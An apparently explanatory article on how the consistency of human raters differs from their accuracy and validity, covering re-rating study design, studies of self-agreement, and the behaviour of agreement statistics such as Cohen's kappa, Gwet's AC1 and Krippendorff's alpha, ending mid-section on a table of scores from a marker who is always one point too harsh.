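# Rater Consistency and Rater Accuracy: Reliability, Validity and Certification in Human Annotation

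## Consistency, agreement and correctness in human ratings

Human annotation is the work of labelling, scoring or comparing things so that other people can use the judgements as data. A rater is a person who does this work, and an item is one thing to judge, such as a sentence, an image, an essay or an answer from an AI model. AI developers train models on raters' labels and evaluate models by asking raters which of two answers is better. Raters also mark essays for examination boards and score patients' symptoms in clinical trials. The usual evidence that a rater is good is consistency, either with the rater's own earlier answers or with colleagues' answers, but neither kind shows that the answers are correct.

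A rater can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rater who sorts social media posts into sarcastic and sincere might read every post at face value. When a passenger stuck on a platform thanks the railway for another wonderful morning, the rater marks the post as sincere. If the rater sees the same posts a month later and gives them the same labels, every sarcastic post will have been mislabeled both times.

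Such a rater might even score well. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to submit sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets of their own and to explain why the sarcastic ones were sarcastic, so each tweet's correct label came from the person who wrote it. Three outside raters then labelled tweets from the collection, and their majority vote was used as the joint label. The majority missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their writers meant sarcastically, and 50 of the 111 tweets it called sarcastic were not. Overall, the majority matched the writers on 383 of 459 tweets, or 83%. A rater who called every tweet sincere would have missed all 87 sarcastic tweets but still matched the writers on 372, or 81%.

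Self-agreement, or intra-rater reliability, is how consistently one rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the true answer, where there is one. Because the true answer can't be looked up for most items, projects score raters against gold labels, which are answers treated as correct, often because experts supplied them. *iSarcasm* uses the labels that writers gave their own texts. Gold labels can be wrong, so measured accuracy is agreement with those labels, not necessarily with the truth. Validity is the broadest of these terms, and covers whether judgements capture the concept they were meant to measure and support the use people make of them.

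### Krippendorff's three grades

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff worked on content analysis, in which people code texts and images by written rules. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, he separates three measures by the faults each can detect. Stability, or self-agreement, is a coder's ability to repeat the same coding later. Replicability, also called reproducibility or inter-rater reliability, is the ability of independent coders to produce the same data from the same instructions. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard, in practice gold labels.

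He ranks the three from weakest to strongest: stability, reproducibility, accuracy. A stability check detects only a coder's inconsistency with their own earlier ratings. A reproducibility check also detects differences between coders. Both problems reduce accuracy, as does any bias that all the coders share. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, matches the terms in the same way and adds that low self-agreement harms both reproducibility and accuracy. The rater who takes every post at face value passes the stability check. A team of such raters also passes the reproducibility check, and only a comparison with the posts' authors would reveal their error.

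Krippendorff nonetheless recommends measuring reproducibility. Trusted standards are rare, and a project that had one for all its material would not need coders. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, likewise call reproducibility arguably the strongest and most feasible kind of reliability to test. This is a sound argument about what a project can feasibly check, but it gives no reason to treat agreement as correctness. The two are easy to confuse because Krippendorff counts accuracy as a kind of reliability, whereas most writers on annotation use "reliability" only for consistency.

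Agreement is also weak evidence of reproducibility unless the raters worked independently. Krippendorff warns that agreement comes out deceptively high when a project recruits close acquaintances, lets coders discuss the instructions or settles doubtful cases by consensus. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings, three experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, according to figures from the original study quoted in Narayanan (2026), *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting real mistakes and some from experts deferring to each other, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

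### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one judgement to the next, because the rater is tired, distracted or undecided. Systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of item. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference with a person's height. Anyone who measures a person repeatedly with a ruler will be slightly off each time, because the ruler tilts or its marks are coarse. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

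$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors average zero, the mean of the readings approaches the true height *h* as the number of readings grows. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more, according to research cited by Jacobs and Wallach. The average height from ten thousand such profiles would be very precise but too high.

The same thing happens with raters. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10, and four markers each mark it four times, forgetting their earlier marks each time.

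| Marker | Four marks | Average | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | None |
| Consistent and wrong | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Systematic |
| Erratic around the right answer | 4, 7, 8, 5 | 6 | Random |
| Erratic and wrong | 2, 6, 3, 5 | 4 | Random and systematic |

If the correct mark for an essay is 6, a marker who always gives it 4 is as self-consistent as one who always gives it 6, and more self-consistent than one whose marks scatter around 6. Yet over repeated readings the scattered marks average out to 6, while the harsh marker's average stays at 4. The difference is much smaller if the essay is read only once, because the scattered marker misses by 1 or 2 marks every time and the harsh marker by 2. Averaging across several markers likewise cancels their independent errors but not any harshness they share.

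Careful raters can differ consistently because they apply different thresholds. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá independently labelled 436 short texts for sarcasm, marking 31%, 41% and 46% of them as sarcastic. A debriefing showed that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence before applying the label. Jimoh and colleagues used the majority vote as the gold label and assessed its quality through agreement between raters. Chance-corrected agreement was high, ranging from 0.67 to 0.87 across pairs of raters, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 in *iSarcasm*.

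High agreement here is good evidence that the three raters interpret the texts in similar ways. But if the strictest rater is the one who understands the writers correctly, the majority label is wrong wherever the other two, with their lower thresholds, both see sarcasm and the strictest does not. The agreement figures are the same whichever rater is correct.

### Accuracy and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Systematic error can occur in the gold labels as well as in the rater, and checking the rater's accuracy against those labels will not detect it. Suppose a company wants raters to identify helpful chatbot answers, but the staff who write the gold labels tend to favor polite ones. A rater with the same bias can score 100% on "helpfulness" even though the labels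 measure politeness.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* uses a bathroom scale to show how a measurement can be consistent but wrong. People who think the scale measures height can get a steadier reading by weighing themselves repeatedly, but it will still be a weight. The mistake is hard to notice because height and weight correlate, so the wrong measure is often roughly right.

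US courts use a scoring system called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach report that its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A forecaster who matched that label in every case would predict arrests perfectly but would misclassify people who commit new crimes and escape arrest, as well as people whom the police arrest by mistake.

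SummEval contains the clearest measured example. Its three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities, with the same instructions. Narayanan calculates the reliability of each panel's average score, on a scale up to 1. For coherence, it is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels are reliable by this measure. But the two panels' averages are almost uncorrelated on all four qualities, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. A rater who matched one panel's scores would therefore appear inaccurate when judged against the other's.

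The study shows that the crowdworkers' scores are useless for comparing systems, however well the crowdworkers agree. The summaries came from 16 systems, and people collect such ratings largely to find out which system writes best. The system that wrote a summary accounts for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores vary with the news article instead, and the crowdworkers may have been rating something real about the articles. Narayanan does not claim that the experts are right, and the panels differed in more than expertise, since only the experts had a second round.

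The sarcasm example also involves a choice of purpose. Oprea and Magdy distinguish sarcasm that an author intends from sarcasm that an audience perceives. Researchers who study public opinion need to know what authors meant, while those who study hate speech may care more about how readers take a post. The 26 tweets that the outside raters missed are errors for the first purpose but may be good data for the second, so nobody can call the raters right or wrong without first defining "sarcastic".

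### Annotation as measurement

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, August 2026) treats annotation as measurement in the social scientist's sense and divides it into four stages. A team first defines its concept (systematization), then turns the definition into instructions and procedures (operationalization), has raters apply them (application), and examines whether the results are reliable and valid (interrogation).

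*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) takes the stages from political science and illustrates them with the example of measuring how much text in a model's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses which groups to consider and narrows "demeaning" to patterns that a reader can spot, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It then chooses raters. Linguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience of being demeaned, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The team writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, tests them in a pilot, and has raters count the patterns in a sample of outputs. Finally, it checks whether the counts measure what it intended. In the example, an imagined colleague reviews the list of patterns and points out that it omits common slurs. No test of raters would have revealed this fault in the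 definition, because a rater who followed the guidelines exactly would have passed over every slur and still scored full marks for accuracy.

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten researchers, all of whom had worked as raters and nine of whom had also managed raters. The interviewees were all based in North America and were recruited through targeted outreach and referrals, so their accounts are better evidence of how problems arise than of how common they are.

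From this material Harvey and colleagues draw five sources of annotation problems. In the sarcasm task they would look something like this:

- **Error:** the rater does not follow the instructions, perhaps from fatigue, or from scanning for keywords instead of reading.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not settle the case, for instance because they leave out rhetorical questions.
- **Impossibility:** the item itself lacks the necessary information. "Great game last night" could go either way for a reader who does not know the result.
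- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the rater's own values, beliefs or assumptions, such as whether a joke about a politician counts as mockery.
- **Identity:** the wrong sort of rater supplied the label, whatever its content. A label from an AI model is a problem in a study of how people read tweets.

All five can look the same from outside, as a rater's answer that doesn't match the gold label, but they need different remedies. Retraining helps with error. Ambiguity and subjectivity call for better instructions or different categories. Impossibility calls for more context or dropping the item, and identity calls for different raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or unanswerable items. *Undesirable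 Biases in NLP* (2022) gives a similar warning about measures of bias in language models: if a measure is unreliable, the theory behind it may still be sound and only the execution may need fixing, while a measure that is invalid for its stated purpose may still work for another.

Teams still rely on agreement between raters, mainly because they can calculate it from two labels on the same item without knowing the correct answer. Of the ten interviewees, seven had calculated inter-rater reliability and four had compared labels with gold labels. Several acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correctness, but felt that outsiders would not accept their data without a high agreement figure.

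That pressure can change what a project measures. One interviewee had studied gender stereotyping in trial transcripts, where lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt each other. The raters could not tell whether to code a broken-up exchange once or three times, so the team made each coded unit of text longer, expecting agreement to rise. A suggestion about a woman's sexual conduct that came up three times in an exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee thought the repetition was part of what would sway a listener.

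## Measuring whether a rater repeats their own judgements

Checking self-agreement requires only some repeated items, with no gold labels or second rater, but few projects do it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) report searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language technology, in September 2022. They found 56 papers that reported self-agreement, out of more than 80,000. Many of the others had no raters to check, but the number is still tiny. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation, and those that gave a reason for the check usually mentioned quality control.

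Even some people who manage raters are unfamiliar with the idea. One of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed responded, "Like, check over your own work?" and doubted that anyone had ever done it. Another called it "low-hanging fruit" for assessing a rater. There is no agreed procedure, so each project has to make several choices, most of which can change the result.

### Designing a re-rating study

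A project first has to choose which items to repeat. A random sample of its items shows how consistent the rater is on their usual work, while a sample of hard items will make the same rater look less consistent. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, asked five procurement experts to sort sentences from sales documents by the reason each one gives for buying, such as better performance or greater safety. Of the 500 sentences, 111 were repeats. Individual experts gave the same answer again between 71% and 90% of the time. Their changes clustered in sentences that offered several reasons at once, so they would have looked more consistent on plainer sentences. A project that wants to study hard cases can include a set number of them and report their results separately.

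Choosing items because raters disagreed on them can also make the raters seem to have converged when they score those items again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. The set included texts on which their first scores had been more than 50 points apart, as well as a control group on which they had nearly matched. In the second round, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.678, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. The raters' scores would have moved closer together even if neither rater had learned anything, because a large gap between two scores is often due to a slip by one rater, and a slip is unlikely to happen twice on the same text.

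The number of repeats depends on whether the project wants to assess a group or an individual. If a rater repeats a share *p* of their answers on *n* items, the margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rater who gives the same answer on 75% of repeated items, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 items, 12 with 50 and 6 with 200. A few repeats per rater are enough for a rough estimate of a whole team's consistency, but not for deciding whom to dismiss.

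Raters should not know which items are repeats, because if they do, they may try to remember their earlier answer or take unusual care. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model. Its eight raters judged how similar pairs of AI-written responses were on a five-point scale. Each rater saw 41 or 42 pairs, including three repeats spread through the sequence. At least 12 other pairs came between a repeat and its original, and the first and last pairs were never repeats. If the second round takes place on another day, mixing the old items with new ones also hides the repeats.

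Qiu and colleagues also swapped the two responses, so that the one first shown on the left appeared on the right. This matters most when raters choose the better of two answers. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer would have 100% self-agreement if every pair came back in the same order, but 0% if every pair came back reversed. However, reversing every repeat makes it impossible to separate the effect of position from ordinary inconsistency. A project can separate them by reversing a random half of the repeats and comparing self-agreement between the two halves.

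Raters must not see their earlier answers when they judge an item again. If the software fills in the old answer, or lets raters reopen finished items, the study will measure how willing they are to leave an answer unchanged. Managers should also avoid discussing the repeated items with raters between rounds, unless they want to measure the effect of the discussion.

Finally, on a scale with several points, the size of a change matters as well as its frequency. Qiu and colleagues collected 24 repeat ratings for each of three questions. Raters gave the same score in 16 of the 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning, and no score changed by more than one point. Scores from different raters for the same pair were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time.

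### How long to wait

Memory inflates self-agreement. Suppose that a rater who judges a set of yes/no items afresh would repeat 70% of their earlier answers. If they remember their answers to 40% of the items and simply give them again, their measured self-agreement is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

After a few months they will have forgotten the answers, but they may also have changed their mind. Suppose they now hold the opposite view on 10% of the items. On those items, the new answer matches the old one only if exactly one of the two was a slip, which happens 30% of the time. Measured self-agreement is then

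$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

The rater is equally careful in both cases, but scores 82% after a short wait and 66% after a long one.

Projects often pay little attention to how much time passes before a rater judges the same item again. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not give enough information to work out this gap. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, when memory is freshest. The longest gaps were a year.

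Abercrombie and colleagues found only two papers that investigated how the time between repeated ratings affects consistency. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were, from −4 to 4. The workers rated 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. Their second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Inconsistency rose as the time between ratings increased.

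In the other paper, *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), annotators marked which words in a Chinese sentence correspond to which words in its English translation. Self-agreement in a pilot was above 90%. According to Abercrombie and colleagues' summary, consistency fell steadily as the gap between annotations increased from one week to two weeks to one month.

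Fading memory or real changes of judgement could explain this decline, and the decline alone can't show which does. Memory seems less likely to explain it for the word links, since few people could recall many of them even after a week. It could explain much of the decline for the sentiment ratings, where some gaps lasted only minutes.

Self-agreement also depends on the task. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), workers rated news summaries twice, a week apart, on a five-point scale, and their ratings changed by 0.92 points on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers changed their ratings by an average of about 0.47 points on a nine-point scale, counting the ratings that stayed the same. A self-agreement figure from one task is therefore a poor standard for another, even if the time between ratings is similar.

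### Sixteen raters, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week gap for their own experiment, partly because of these two papers. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown that it is the best gap.

The raters were crowdworkers in the United States, all with English as their first language and a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform. They did four tasks. They decided whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, and whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the fourth task, called anaphora, they decided whether an expression referred to anything, as "it" does in "it broke" but not in "it rained". Thirty workers began the first task, and 16 completed both rounds of all four.

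Each task had 50 items, taken from published datasets. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which the original raters had disagreed a lot.

| Task | Possible labels | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
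| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters changed about a quarter of their answers. Because of how the items were selected, this probably overstates how often they would change their answers on ordinary material. Dropout may have had the opposite effect, if the 16 raters who finished were also the most careful. An earlier hate speech study by Abercrombie's group used the same platforms and a similar gap between ratings, and found self-agreement of 74.5%.

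Some of the matches happen by chance, especially when there are only two labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 for agreement between raters.

Overall, two different raters disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.8% of the time, about three-quarters as often. A project that had measured only disagreement between raters would have missed this inconsistency and might have attributed all the disagreement to differences of opinion.

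The experiment provides weaker evidence about which raters were the most consistent. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If all 16 raters had been equally consistent, chance would still have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points with 200 items each. Chance could therefore account for about half of the variance between raters.

### Subjective or ambiguous?

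Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement could also explain why raters disagree. If one rater always calls a joke offensive and another never does, they probably hold different views. If both keep changing their answers, the joke may be unclear. The resulting matrix can describe a single item or a whole dataset:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
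| **High self-agreement** | Subjective: raters hold different but stable views | Straightforward item, good-quality labels |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or a change in values between rounds |

Low self-agreement should rarely occur alongside high agreement between raters, because people who can't repeat their own answers will seldom match anyone else's. One exception would be a change in public attitudes between rounds, such as the one that followed the #MeToo movement. Raters might then agree with one another in both rounds but give different answers in the second.

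The matrix can't identify correct answers, even in principle. If a whole team reads sarcastic posts literally, those posts will still fall in the "straightforward" cell.

To test the matrix, Abercrombie and colleagues needed an independent judgement of whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Two postdoctoral researchers in language technology labelled the items and settled their differences in discussion with a third author. If the matrix worked, patterns of agreement should have differed between the three groups of items, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.26).

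Raters were more consistent, both with themselves and with each other, on offensive language and anaphora than on sentiment and entailment. This contradicted a second prediction by Abercrombie and colleagues, who had expected offensive language and sentiment to be more subjective than entailment and anaphora, which people usually consider objective.

The first test may have failed because of the labels used to check the matrix. Before their discussion, the two researchers' agreement (kappa) was only 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. If experts can't agree on which items are ambiguous, their labels aren't a good check on whether the matrix finds them. Each item's self-agreement also came from just 16 raters, so by the formula above it had a margin of error of about 22 points, enough to put many items in the wrong cell. In fact, 9% of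 items landed in the cell that should be nearly empty.

The experiment therefore neither supports the matrix nor rules it out. Harvey and colleagues still recommend measuring self-agreement alongside inter-rater reliability to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. The idea is plausible, but a project that tries it should also ask raters why they changed particular answers. The procurement experts, for example, often changed their answers on sentences that gave two good reasons to buy, where the rules allowed them to name only one. Those sentences may be clear, and letting experts choose two categories might help more than rewriting the definitions.

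### When raters improve

A rater who becomes more accurate has to change some answers. Suppose someone labels 100 posts as sarcastic or sincere and gets 60 right, then labels them again after some practice and gets 80 right. They must have changed at least 20 answers, so their self-agreement is at most 80%. A colleague who made the same 40 mistakes both times would have a self-agreement of 100%.

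Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, looked for this kind of learning in 25 raters, five each from psychologists, communication experts, educators, parents and adolescents. The raters read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Each rater labelled 30 texts in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

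Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels was low, at 0.442 after correcting for chance. On average, they kept only 65% of the technique labels they had first assigned. By the usual standard, these raters would look unreliable.

However, some of the changes had a clear direction. Random slips should roughly cancel out, with about as many changes from one label to another as the reverse. In the second round, raters used the broad label "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more, though the total number of labels hardly changed. Markiewicz and colleagues think the raters had learned to tell similar techniques apart. The raters also worked faster and felt more competent and more certain of their answers.

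The study had no gold labels, so none of this proves that the new answers were better. People can become faster and more confident while picking up a bad habit, and a change in one direction could also be drift. Agreement between raters rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which is not statistically significant. It rose slightly more among the psychologists and communication experts, from 0.383 to 0.405.

Markiewicz and colleagues also used the labels to teach language models to recognise the techniques. A model given 30 labelled examples scored slightly higher with the second-round labels than with the first-round ones, 0.536 against 0.521. But they tested the model against the same raters' labels for the other texts. The raters had produced both those labels and the second-round labels after a session to clear up misunderstandings, which followed the first 30 texts. The higher score may only show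 that these two sets of labels were more alike.

The experts had higher self-agreement than the other raters (0.514 against 0.394) and showed more signs of improvement, so learning probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency in this study. A study could test this by including some items with trusted gold labels in both rounds and counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

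One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought self-agreement was especially important for subjective tasks, because a rater's understanding of the concept changes as they work through the data.

### Consistent about one thing, inconsistent about another

A rater may repeat one part of a judgement much more reliably than another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, October 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

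| Myth | Self-agreement on boundaries (kappa) | Self-agreement on labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader, Shvets, divided the texts in similar places each time but often labelled the segments differently. Shvets had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. The long gaps between readings can't explain the difference between the two columns either, because both columns come from the same readings.

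Many of the label changes were shifts in where a role began. In two of the myths, the reader assigned much the same sequence of roles in each reading, but started a given role one step earlier or later. Shvets noticed this pattern while looking through the results and designed a test for it afterwards, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new data.

Shvets also had three families of AI models repeat the task and found no such consistent difference between boundaries and labels. Shvets suggests that supposedly human annotations might be suspect if their labels are as stable as their boundaries. It is far too early to use this as a test, because the study had only one human reader and the pattern could be peculiar to Shvets or to these myths. Shvets proposes repeating the study with a panel of readers and adding a second reading after a short gap, to separate uncertainty in the moment from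 reinterpretation over months.

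## Agreement statistics and what each one leaves out

Abercrombie and colleagues' 16 raters repeated 74.2% of their answers after two weeks, yet their kappa was only 0.23. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the reader knows how they are calculated.

Every agreement statistic compares two or more sets of judgements on the same items. One set is the rater's answers, and another may be the rater's own earlier answers, a colleague's answers or gold labels. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that people often call agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability", but the formulas are the same.

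### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{matching items}}{\text{all items}}$$

Percent agreement is easy to understand, and when a rater's labels are compared with gold labels, it is the rater's measured accuracy. However, raters can match by luck. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of marking the places where a scientific text renames a gene. Only about 200 of the 19,000 words belong to such passages. If two raters each mark 200 words with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text.

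Cohen's kappa, published by Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement to expect if both raters assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they really did. For a yes/no task in which rater A says yes to a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of the items and rater B to a share *p<sub>B</sub>*,

$$P_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

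Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The two gene raters would have a kappa of about −0.01.

Cohen's kappa compares only two sets of labels and counts every disagreement as equally bad. Fleiss's kappa works for larger groups of raters, but it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Because the two can differ on the same data, Artstein asks researchers who report "kappa" to say which one they mean.

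### The prevalence problem

Suppose two raters answer yes or no on 100 items and agree on 90 of them. They both say yes to 45 items and both say no to 45, and the ten disagreements split evenly, so each rater says yes 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.50, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

Now suppose that they both say yes to 88 items and both say no to only 2, with the same ten disagreements. Each rater says yes 93 times, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87, and

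$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} = 0.23$$

The raters agree just as often as before, but kappa has fallen by more than two-thirds. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. When both raters use one label most of the time, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements make up most of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

They also described a second paradox, in which kappa is higher for raters who use the labels at different rates. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, 45 yes and 15 no. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.12. If rater A says yes in all 40, kappa rises to 0.25, even though rater A is far more lenient than rater B. The different rates lower the agreement expected by chance, so the same 60 matches produce a higher kappa.

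Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement separately for yes and for no. If *a* is the number of items where both said yes, *d* the number where both said no, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then

$$p_{pos} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

The formula for no is the same, with *d* in place of *a*:

$$p_{neg} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

In the balanced project, agreement is 0.90 on both yes and no. In the mostly-yes project, it is 0.95 on yes but only 0.29 on no, because each rater said no to seven items and only two of those items were the same.

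So the low kappa means there is little evidence that these raters can pick out the same "no" items, though they may still be careful. Suppose two raters each get 95% of both the true yes items and the true no items right, and make their mistakes independently. Their expected kappa is 0.81 if half the items are truly yes, but 0.45 if only 5% are. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so comparing kappas from projects with different mixes can be badly misleading.

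### Proposed replacements for kappa

Byrt and colleagues proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which equals 2*P<sub>o</sub>* − 1 for two labels. It removes the paradoxes by ignoring how often raters use each label, so it contains no more information than percent agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B, which squares the number of matches on each label, adds up the squares, and divides by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each label.

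The best-known replacement is Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but replaces *P<sub>e</sub>* with

$$\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the average share of items to which the two raters say yes. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin on the rest. A near-even mix of labels is then a possible sign of guessing, while a lopsided mix suggests that the raters were mostly certain.

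The table compares these coefficients on the two projects above and on a third, in which one rater says yes to every item without reading any and the other says yes to 93.

| Coefficient | Balanced | Mostly yes | One rater always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
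| Bangdiwala's B | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Only kappa exposes the rater who isn't reading. This is a serious objection to using any of the replacements to screen raters.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why AC1 behaves this way. Its chance-agreement term, γ, is the probability that two independent raters who both say yes at the rate π *disagree*. This probability shrinks as labels become lopsided, so AC1 rises where kappa falls. In their most extreme example, two raters each say no to 10% of items, but never to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

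Supporters of AC1 want a coefficient that stays close to percent agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases for schizoid personality disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1 and AC1 from 0.757 to 1. The study treats the higher AC1 values as more reasonable because agreement was high. But agreement is bound to be high when most patients lack the disorder, which is why coefficients correct for chance.

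The dispute is about whether raters who choose one label far more often than the others do so from certainty or habit, and label counts alone can't settle that. Vach and Gerke leave open the possibility that AC1 could be used separately, with its own scale for interpreting its values. For rater checks, I would not replace kappa with AC1. Reporting kappa with the full table of counts is safer.

### Krippendorff's alpha

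Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from all raters' labels. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, while for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits large projects where each rater labels only some of the items.

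For two raters, unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of items grows. Scott's pi is an older coefficient that also pools the raters' labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, states that alpha equals Cohen's kappa under these conditions, which isn't quite right. In the example with 60% agreement, kappa doubled once all the disagreements ran in one direction, but alpha is 0.13 in both cases. Alpha does share kappa's prevalence problem, and is 0.24 for the mostly-yes project.

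Pooling different kinds of items can also hide poor agreement. Artstein describes a study in which four raters scored the coherence of a conversational character's replies from 1 to 5. Overall alpha was 0.786. It was 0.794 for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097, close to chance, for the evasive replies the character gave when it had not understood, which made up about half the data. The overall figure was high because the raters agreed that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones, even though they barely agreed on which evasive replies were more coherent than others.

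Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of elephants and mice. Two people who can't tell a heavy mouse from a light one, or a heavy elephant from a light one, will still agree almost perfectly across the whole collection. A project should therefore calculate agreement separately for each kind of item.

### A marker who is always one point too harsh

With numerical scores, a rater can rank every essay correctly and still get every score wrong. This happens, for example, if five essays have gold scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the rater gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

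| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.44 |
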